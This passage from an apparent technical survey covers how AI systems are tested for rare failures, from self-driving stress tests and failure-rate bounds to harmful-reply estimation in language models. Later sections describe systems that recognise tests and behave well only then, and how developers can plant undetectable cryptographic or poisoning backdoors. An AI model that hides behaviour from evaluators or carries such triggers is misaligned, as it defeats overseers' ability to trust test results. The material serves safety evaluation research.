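where d_t is the distance in metres at time t. If the closest approaches in three runs are 6, 2.6 and 1.5 metres, the margins are 4, 0.6 and −0.5. Only the third run breaks the rule, but the second is a better starting point for a search than the first. Corso and colleagues call this number robustness, a narrower use of the word than Freiesleben and Grote's.

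An optimiser then searches for disturbances that reduce the margin. One option is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a scenario. It keeps any change that reduces the margin and sometimes keeps one that increases it, so that it doesn't get stuck at a near miss. It accepts an increase of Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), so a larger β means it accepts increases less often. With β = 2, it has about a 37 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the margin from 0.6 to 1.1.

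Other methods combine promising scenarios or build a tree of the situations the car can reach. Methods that search over whole sequences of disturbances have trouble with long scenarios, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a tool that reduces the work by predicting near misses in runs without failures. It then makes small changes around those moments, which turned many of the near misses into failures.

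An optimiser guided only by the margin may find very unlikely failures, such as one that requires a sensor to misplace a moose by 40 metres. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead. It trains a program by trial and error to choose the disturbances. At each step before the run ends, the program receives a reward of log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a penalty.

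Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable series that causes a failure has the highest total. If errors are independent, three with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and a total of −6.9. Two with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.001 have a joint probability of 0.00025 and a total of −8.3. The program therefore learns to choose the three moderate errors.

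### A commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving programs, which fail easily. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two of them to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random errors distorted its perceived position. With ordinary random errors, a simple driving program crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs, while the commercial software didn't crash in any of its 2,000 runs.

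After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs. The same error patterns also caused a collision in every run when the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres nearer or farther. The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generator of error patterns, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. It caused collisions in only about 3 per cent of 300 runs, but these were generally more probable under the researchers' model of the errors. They were also more varied than those from adaptive stress testing, which tends to find variations on one pattern.

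The 94.6 per cent figure measures how often a program trained to cause collisions succeeded, not the truck's crash rate. The model of sensor errors was also deliberately pessimistic, so a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well on the road.

A collision does not always indicate a fault in the driving software. Of the nine collisions that the diffusion method found, Warner and colleagues attributed five to the software and judged the other four unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. A simulated collision also depends on the simulator, so engineers need to check that the same sequence of events could happen on a real road.

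If a search finds no failures, the tester has to decide when to stop. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest region of possible scenarios that contains no test. If a tester tries moose at distances of 10, 20, 60 and 70 metres, the largest gap runs from 20 to 60, so the dispersion between 10 and 70 metres is 20 metres. More tests can reduce it. But to conclude that every distance in that range is safe, the tester would also have to know that each passed test guarantees safe behaviour up to 20 metres either side, and a search that finds no failures can't establish that.

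## Estimating failure rates by sampling

To estimate how often a system fails in use, a tester draws inputs at random from those it receives in use and counts the failures. A directed search can't provide this estimate. If the tester finds no failures, the number of inputs tested still gives an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

### The bound after a clean test

Suppose a road system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n passes, the tester can rule out every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. With 95 per cent confidence, this leaves

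p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure-free trials | Exact bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

A 95 per cent confidence level means that, whatever the true failure rate, a tester using this method will state a bound below it at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the bound, since that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

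A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system, so the count starts again from zero.

The truck software that Warner and colleagues tested had no crashes in 2,000 ordinary simulated runs. The upper bound on its crash rate is therefore 0.15 per cent, or about one crash in 670 such runs, which is far from enough to show that a truck is safe.

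### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. To support that figure by testing alone, a system would have to run for about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. A thousand identical cars running the system day and night would need 340 years. A million would need about four months, but putting that many cars on the road would mean releasing the system before the test was finished.

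Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* in response to requirements like this one. They argue that engineers often can't meet such targets and, more often, can't show that they have met them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that testers can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

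Knowing how a system is built doesn't necessarily shorten the test. Suppose a car has two separately written braking programs. Each fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the car is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the programs fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives one dangerous hour in ten billion. But they may not be independent, because the same foggy image could make both fail. Measuring directly how often they fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

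One reply is that testers seldom start from complete ignorance. Suppose design evidence justifies a probability c that the system can't fail at all in the stated conditions. If it can fail, its failure rate is unknown. After n failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next hour is then at most about

((1 − c)/c) × 0.37/n.

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up during the test, and a very rare one adds little to the risk. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in n hours. The 0.37 is the chance that such a fault causes no failure during the test. Reaching one in a billion takes about 41 million hours (4,700 years) of testing with c = 0.9, but only about 3,700 hours (five months) with c = 0.99999.

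In the second case nearly all of the assurance comes from the design evidence, so the difficulty is in justifying odds of 100,000 to 1 before the test begins. This may be possible for a short program that engineers have checked mathematically, but it is much harder for a vision network, which nobody expects to be free of errors.

Most reliability requirements are less extreme. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but notes that it is hard to demonstrate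 ultra-high reliability that way.

### Testing against a threshold

A tester often needs to know only whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that checks this using only inputs and outputs. The tester sets a limit θ, a margin η and a permitted chance of error δ. If the true failure rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is between these two values, it may return either answer.

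The direct approach is to estimate the failure rate precisely and compare it with the limit. For a limit of 10 per cent, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a 1 per cent chance of error, the standard calculation requires more than 55 million samples. If the true rate is 30 per cent, almost none of that precision is needed.

PROVERO instead begins with easy comparisons. To separate shares of θ₁ or less from shares above θ₂, it needs

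N = [(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)²] × ln(1/δ)

samples. At δ = 0.01, separating 5 per cent from 10 per cent takes about 1,300 samples, and separating 9 from 10 takes about 43,000. PROVERO therefore tries wide gaps first, on both sides of the limit, and halves them until one comparison gives a clear answer. In the example with a true share of 30 per cent, Baluta and colleagues report that 4,246 samples are enough. If the true share is very close to the limit, the tool needs roughly as many samples as the direct approach.

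Checking the results repeatedly and using them to decide when to stop sampling normally invalidates the stated confidence. PROVERO avoids this by dividing the permitted probability of error among all the comparisons it might make.

Baluta and colleagues used the tool to measure the share of slightly altered copies of an image that get a different label from the original. This share can be high even when the nearest failure is far away, and low when it is close. The share is therefore useful for judging the risk from random specks of dirt, but the risk from an attacker depends on how close the nearest failure is.

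The two measures tend to rise together. For each image, the researchers found the largest range of changes within which PROVERO certified the share of failures as very small. They compared this range with the smallest successful change found by attacks with access to the network's internals. The correlation was 0.96 for one network and attack but 0.39 for another, so the sampled range can't replace a search for failures.

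### Reaching rare failures in stages

Even with PROVERO, a tester needs many samples to say anything about a failure that occurs once in a million trials. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For a photograph of a car, s could be the system's score for its best wrong label minus its score for "car". With intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to zero,

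P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given the level before).

The program estimates each factor in turn:

1. Draw 10,000 altered copies of the photograph at random and score them.
2. Set the level so that the highest-scoring tenth reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any that would take its score below the level.
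5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

If each of five levels keeps a tenth of the copies and three tenths of the final set fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other methods had already proved that 172 of 500 properties could fail and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples for each property, missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on an image network with about two million parameters, at settings where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

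The method doesn't work if the tester sees only final decisions, because these give no intermediate levels. The score also has to rise as images get closer to a failure. If a failure depends on a hidden trigger that has no effect until it is complete, keeping the highest-scoring images doesn't bring the search any closer to it. Webb and colleagues stop the program once its estimate drops below a chosen minimum, so a result of zero doesn't rule out failures rarer than that.

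### Rare replies from language models

A language model can give a different reply each time it receives the same prompt, so a tester can ask how often a prompt leads to a harmful reply. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

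The method is a form of splitting. The model writes many replies in parallel, and the program pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups. It copies replies from the rare groups and drops some from the common ones, adjusting each reply's weight so that the total probability of every group stays the same. At the end it adds up the weights of the harmful replies to estimate the failure rate. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes individual estimates vary more.

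One test of the method used a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Grouping unfinished stories by toxicity score alone did worse than plain sampling, which would have needed only 0.38 times as many samples for the same precision. A story that will turn toxic often shows no sign of it in the first few words. Grouping by the network's internal activity at first and by toxicity later did better than plain sampling, which would have needed 2.16 times as many samples. For a different prompt, grouping by toxicity score alone gave an average estimate within 1 per cent of the reference value.

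Estimates from individual runs vary widely around the averages. Over 40 runs with the better grouping, the estimates averaged 12.9 in a million with a standard deviation of 20 in a million. A tester limited to one run of 14,336 samples might get an estimate several times too high, or zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They shifted a model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The results matched those of plain sampling but needed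 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Altering the model requires access to its weights, so a tester who can only send prompts can't use this version of the method.

Angell and colleagues also found that a single reply can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, gave one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 per cent had produced at least one. The wording of a request also mattered. For another model, Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million for one request but 19 per cent for a rewording with much the same meaning, so a precise estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts.

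*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how likely rare behaviour is from exploring what it looks like. A tester may need to do both, since a developer can't work out what to repair from a probability alone.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each prompt in the small set, they estimate the probability that the reply will show the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the threshold that this probability exceeds for one prompt in n. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the small set and extend it to larger n.

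On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it becomes −2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.69 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6 and 2 per cent. The tester would then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to work about one time in fifty, without having seen any prompt that effective.

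In the main tests, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. A simpler method fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts rather than just the worst ten, and its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time.

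Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment looked for a telltale keyword in full replies. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, because the line has to go only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and ten points can't show whether the line stays straight over that range. Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast using their own estimates, but they used 30 per cent of a collection of prompts to predict the other 70 per cent, which is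 a much smaller extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. Users who reword a prompt after a refusal break this assumption.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Random sampling can sometimes rule out all failures within a certain distance of an input, provided the tester changes the system first. In randomized smoothing, the new system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them with the original network, and returns the most common label.

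The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, added separately to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the original network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed system then keeps that label for every image closer than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the area under a standard bell curve lies. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their colour values.

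The formula comes from a worst case in which the network's label changes at a flat boundary a distance r from the image. A noisy copy crosses only if the noise pushes it more than r towards the boundary, so the share that stays on the original side is Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives the formula. If the image moves towards the boundary by less than r, more than half of its noisy copies are still on the original side and the vote doesn't change. A flat boundary is the worst case because no other shape with the same p would let a smaller move change the vote.

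The tester cannot try every noisy copy, so they use a lower bound on p, found in the same way as the bound for failure-free trials. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, then with 99.9 per cent confidence p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. The radius grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.2 when 1,000 copies all get the same label to 2.2 when a million do.

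A radius of 1.9 is small for a photograph. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.7, and changing two this way moves it by 2.4, which is outside the guarantee. Darkening every colour value by one hundredth in a 224 by 224 pixel image moves it by 3.9, so this certificate can't cover the change from day to dusk. Increasing σ would give a larger radius for the same p, but heavier noise also hides the animal, so fewer copies agree.

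The certificate covers the smoothed system, not the original network. If the car runs the original network because it has no time to take a vote on every frame, a very small change to a certified image could still cause a failure. The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, so the label may be wrong.

Smoothing also changes which network a developer should prefer. Baluta and colleagues compare two networks, one whose nearest failure is farther away and one with fewer failures overall. The second can be better for smoothing because the vote depends on how many noisy copies get the wrong label, so a single nearby failure hardly affects it.

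### What counts as a trial

The bound of 3/n assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a tester has 10,000 video frames from 20 encounters with moose, and the car's system handles every frame correctly. Counting each frame as a trial gives a bound of 0.03 per cent. But the frames in one encounter show the same animal in the same light, and the system may well get all of them right or all of them wrong. If so, the tester effectively has only 20 trials, and the bound is 14 per cent.

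The trials must also come from the conditions of use. If a system passes 3,000 trials in summer, the tester can claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent only for summer conditions. If snow covers the road for a tenth of the year, the system could fail on every snowy day, a rate of 10 per cent over the year, and still have passed the test. If the trials had been spread across the year, about 300 would have involved snow, and passing those would limit the failure rate in snow to about 1 per cent. The tester can give snowy trials more weight if there are too few of them, but this cannot help if there are none.

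### When the system learns between trials

The third assumption is that the system does not change between inputs. Baluta and colleagues allow for networks that respond at random, but the response to one input must not depend on what the network computed for earlier inputs. A system that forms categories as it processes inputs violates this assumption.

Suppose a frozen copy of the road system passes 3,000 trials, which gives a bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. The original goes back on the road, encounters moose in snow and forms a new category for them. The boundaries between the existing categories shift, and some white lorries now fall into the new one. The 3,000 trials tested only the earlier version, so without further evidence the only certain limit on the new version's failure rate is 100 per cent.

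Some of the old evidence can be saved by comparing the two versions. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version would have failed too or the two versions respond differently. Hence

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions respond differently).

To estimate the last term, the tester freezes both versions, gives them the same fresh images from the conditions of use, and compares their braking. Nobody has to label the images or decide which response is right. If the versions respond identically to 3,000 images, the tester can be at least 90 per cent confident that the new version's failure rate is at most about 0.2 per cent, since each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The calculation becomes less useful as the versions diverge, and a version that has learned something worthwhile should respond differently to some images.

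Alternatively, the tester can test every version from scratch. If the system updates itself every night and each version needs 3,000 clean trials, the tester needs about 1.1 million trials a year. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so on average up to 18 of the year's 365 bounds could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them at once, the tester needs about 8,900 clean trials per version, or 3.2 million a year.

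Testers can also test the whole learning process. In each trial, a copy of the system starts from the same initial state, learns from its own stream of images for a season, and passes only if it never fails unacceptably. Learning takes place within each trial, so it no longer invalidates the count. After 300 independent trials without an unacceptable failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of such seasons would include one.

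| | Testing each version | Testing the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | One scene given to a frozen copy | A whole season of learning and driving |
| What the bound limits | Failures per scene for that version | Share of seasons that include a failure |
| When it stops applying | At the next update | When seasons become longer or the images change in kind |
| Main cost | Thousands of new trials after every update | Hundreds of complete seasons |

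A company deciding whether to install tonight's update needs the bound for that version, because an average over possible histories could hide a car that has learned something dangerous from an unusual winter. If the company is deciding whether to let its cars learn at all, it needs the bound for the learning process, which it can't get from any number of tests on a single version.

A process test covers only the length of history that the tester tried. Given the decline that Xiong and colleagues found over repeated sessions, 300 one-session histories without a failure would be little evidence about a system that learns over ten sessions. The histories also have to be independent. If a thousand cars share what they learn every night, and one misclassifies a moose as a lorry, that error can change all the others by morning, so the fleet counts as a single trial.

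## Proofs of what queries alone cannot establish

Sampling can put an upper bound on how often a system fails, but it can't show that the system never will. For a simple enough machine, a tester can determine everything it will ever do from a finite number of queries. But this depends on an assumption that is unlikely to hold for a system that forms its own categories.

### Machines with a limited number of states

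A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. For each input, it produces an output and either moves to another state or stays where it is. The input and the current state alone determine both the output and the next state. A turnstile, for example, has a locked state and an unlocked one. A coin unlocks it, and a push lets someone through only when it is unlocked.

In 1956 Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine that behaves correctly for the first N inputs and goes wrong on the next one will pass every test.

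A tester can avoid this problem by assuming a maximum number of states. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently in the 1970s, compares a machine with a specification, itself a finite-state machine that always behaves correctly. The tester resets the machine before each test, which has three steps:

1. Apply inputs that should bring the machine to a chosen state.
2. Apply a sequence of further inputs.
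3. Apply inputs whose outputs help to show which state the machine has reached.

The full set of tests is finite. It covers every state in the specification and, in step 2, every sequence up to a certain length. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if the machine passes and has no more states than the specification, it will give the right outputs for all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

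The cost rises quickly if the machine may have extra states. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to

n² × k^(e+1),

where n is the number of states in the specification, k the number of possible inputs and e the number of extra states. Each extra state therefore multiplies the number of tests by k.

Suppose a keypad has ten digits and shows "closed" after each key press. It might be a dummy that never opens, which needs only one state. Or it might be a lock with a six-digit code, which needs six states to track how many correct digits it has received. After a reset, only one of the million six-digit sequences reveals the difference. The formula also gives a million for one state, ten inputs and five extra states. At one sequence a second, trying them all would take about 12 days for a six-digit code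 and 317 years for a ten-digit one.

Vaandrager and Melse note that testers usually can't sensibly assume a small limit on the number of extra states, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose limiting depth instead. On the keypad, the tester would assume that every state is at most five key presses from the reset. The same million tests then cover machines with up to 111,111 states, rather than six. But a lock with a seven-digit code violates this assumption too, and would still pass the tests.

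The road system satisfies neither assumption unless engineers design it to. If it learns from every image, its state includes everything it has learned so far, and it could in principle behave well for 10,000 images and badly after that. Capping its memory limits the number of states, but the limit is too high to be useful, since even 1,000 bits of memory allow more than 10^301 states. A frozen copy that handles each image separately has only one state, but every possible image is a separate input.

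The road system also has no complete specification. Some programs work without one by building a model of a machine from its responses and then testing the machine against the model. Those that test with the W-method still need an upper limit on the machine's number of states.

### A trigger that is rare in tests

Tests of a frozen copy can still be misleading if the conditions in which it fails are rarer in tests than in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large the resulting error can be. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger for failure, and δ the share of inputs in use that do. Let L be the average harm with the trigger minus the average harm without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Srivastava's examples is a car that was tested with little snow but is driven only in a snowy region.

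The proof compares two systems that behave identically except in snow, where only one of them is safe. With probability (1 − ε)^m, a set of m random tests contains no snow, and the two systems then produce the same record. The tester has to give both the same estimate of risk, although their true risks differ by at least δL. The errors in the two estimates therefore add up to at least δL, so one of them must be at least half that. Srivastava uses a slightly looser argument, which shows that for at least one of the two systems

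expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose snow appears in one test image in 100,000 but in half the images in use, and the unsafe system always fails in snow and never otherwise. Then ε = 10⁻⁵, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 10,000 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that the tester has seen no snow. The true failure rate in use is 50 per cent for the unsafe system and zero for the other, and the tester's estimate will be wrong by an average of at least 11 percentage points for at least one of them. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound, the tester needs about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing snow.

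A tester who thinks of snow can simply add more pictures of it. The result matters most for triggers that nobody has thought of.

A system that recognises tests is an extreme case, because its trigger is the absence of a test. It might detect that a simulated road looks artificial or that a prompt reads like an exam question, and behave well only then. Its trigger is rare in tests but present in nearly all use, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum error in the example rises to 0.23. Srivastava cites evidence that AI models can tell tests from real use, but gives no figure for how often they do. Testers can make recognition harder by using inputs recorded in real use. If no set of inputs is more than 2 percentage points more common in use than in tests, a trigger found in one test in 100,000 can occur in at most about 2 per cent of use. But it is hard to show that test inputs and real inputs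 are that similar in every respect the system might detect.

### Testers who choose their queries

Srivastava also considers testers who use earlier responses to choose the next query. Srivastava makes their choices useless by scattering the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every new query has the same probability ε of hitting it. The expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about two in a million for the numbers above. This is far below 0.11 because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in tests, and so adds little to the average risk.

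Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large error even when testers choose their queries. The construction relies on a one-way function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, called a trapdoor. Each input to the system has two parts, and the system misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random inputs almost never match in this way, but someone with the secret can construct matching inputs at will, so every input the system receives in use could be a trigger. An efficient testing program without the secret has at most a negligible chance of finding one.

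The proof assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also requires that the tester can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could choose any second part, calculate the matching first part and submit the pair. Someone also has to put the triggers into the inputs used on the road. These conditions might hold in a case of sabotage, but not when the hazard is snow.

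Srivastava contrasts these limits with what a tester can do with a probe, a program that predicts from the system's internal state whether the trigger is present. Suppose the probe detects 90 per cent of triggers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other inputs. Srivastava's formula then requires about 15,400 inputs from actual use, and as many from tests, to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

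But a tester who has inputs from actual use and can judge the responses doesn't need the probe. Counting the failures among 185 such inputs is enough to reach the same precision, by a standard bound on the error of an average. The white-box tester's advantage therefore comes from access to these inputs and is weak evidence about the value of internal inspection.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof for the white-box tester has a gap. The proof treats an average over only the flagged inputs as if it were based on the whole sample. The argument about random tests is much simpler and doesn't depend on that proof.

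### Faults that someone has hidden

Cryptography can also hide a fault that the developer plants. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's decision when an application contains a secret trigger.

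One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one with the matching public key. The company builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats most of the application as a message, and treats a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature for it. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise it decides as it would have without the checker.

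Even a tester who can query both the original classifier and the altered one can't feasibly find an application on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Someone who examined the weights might notice the checker, since it isn't hidden, but still couldn't produce a valid signature.

Another of their constructions resists inspection as well. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and fixed and only the last set is trained. The company uses the agreed training method and data but replaces the random weights with others that only look random. Adding a secret pattern to any input then reverses the output of every hidden unit, and therefore the final decision. Telling these weights from random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.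 Cryptographers also use these problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

These results limit what anyone can certify about a finished network. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest company could add an undetectable backdoor to them. Every input to an altered classifier would have a failure nearby, yet any efficient test that reliably passed the robust classifiers would pass the altered ones too.

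Randomized smoothing avoids this obstacle because it certifies a new system built around the original. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar use of random noise as a defence. This defence works only if the changes that activate the backdoor are small compared with the noise, and a company that knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems. Someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger failures than the secret provides. The tampering is still undetectable, but it gives the company no special power over the classifier.

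The construction extends to deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random transformation that compresses the input, the later layers roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. If the compression is strong enough, honest and dishonest training produce almost the same distribution of weights, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell them apart.

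As Mahran describes it, this backdoor makes the system produce almost the same output for two quite different inputs that it would otherwise tell apart. Someone who knows the secret can demonstrate the fault with two queries, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can find a comparable pair without the secret.

All these constructions require control over the weights or the randomness used in training. An attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is itself a way to learn that rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many such examples as the attacker used can recover the installed rule by running the same procedure.

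Kaneko tested this on four language models using two rules that depended on a secret. With the easier rule, the attack and the defender's recovery of the rule improved together as the number of examples grew. With the harder rule, neither did better than chance. But the argument relies on the defender already having examples of the trigger, and it doesn't show how to find out whether a fault exists.

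Sometimes a user can make a fault harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers on a clock face, where counting past the last number returns to zero. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out u. The three steps are all correct in the same attempt at least 55 per cent of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum.

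This method uses only queries, but the user has to know in advance that the right answers follow a rule such as x + y = (x + u) + (y − u), and nobody knows a comparable rule for a task like recognising moose. The paper proves similar results for tasks where the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules.

### What queries can certify

The main objection to these impossibility results is that they describe worst cases. Srivastava acknowledges the bounds don't imply that typical trained systems have hidden triggers, and the undetectable backdoors require a dishonest developer. The proofs show that no test can work for every system, but a tester who knows something about how a system is built may be able to certify it.

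*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies when a tester can use queries to estimate the share of inputs that a classifier either gets wrong or would label differently after a permitted small change. It calls a class of classifiers certifiable if a limited number of queries is enough to estimate this share for any member of the class.

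In the simplest example, the inputs are points on a flat sheet, which the classifier divides with a straight line. A perturbation can move a point anywhere within a diamond whose corners are one unit from it. The tester queries the point and the four corners. A line that crosses the diamond must separate at least one corner from the centre, so if all five labels agree, no permitted change can alter the label. With 738 random points whose correct labels are known, the tester needs 3,690 queries to estimate the share of inputs that stay correctly labelled under every permitted change, to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

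If a perturbation can instead move the point anywhere within a circle, no fixed number of queries is enough, because the line might cut off a thin sliver of the circle that contains none of the queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues solve this by accepting either answer when the nearest change of label is only just outside the circle. The tester then queries the corners of a polygon that fits between the circle and a slightly larger one. Eight corners are enough if the larger circle's radius is 10 per cent greater, and 23 if it is 1 per cent greater.

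This tolerance doesn't help with classifiers that give one label to a single point on the sheet and the opposite label to all the others. However many points the tester queries, the exceptional one could be somewhere else. Yet this class is very simple by a standard measure of complexity. Its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination, is only one.

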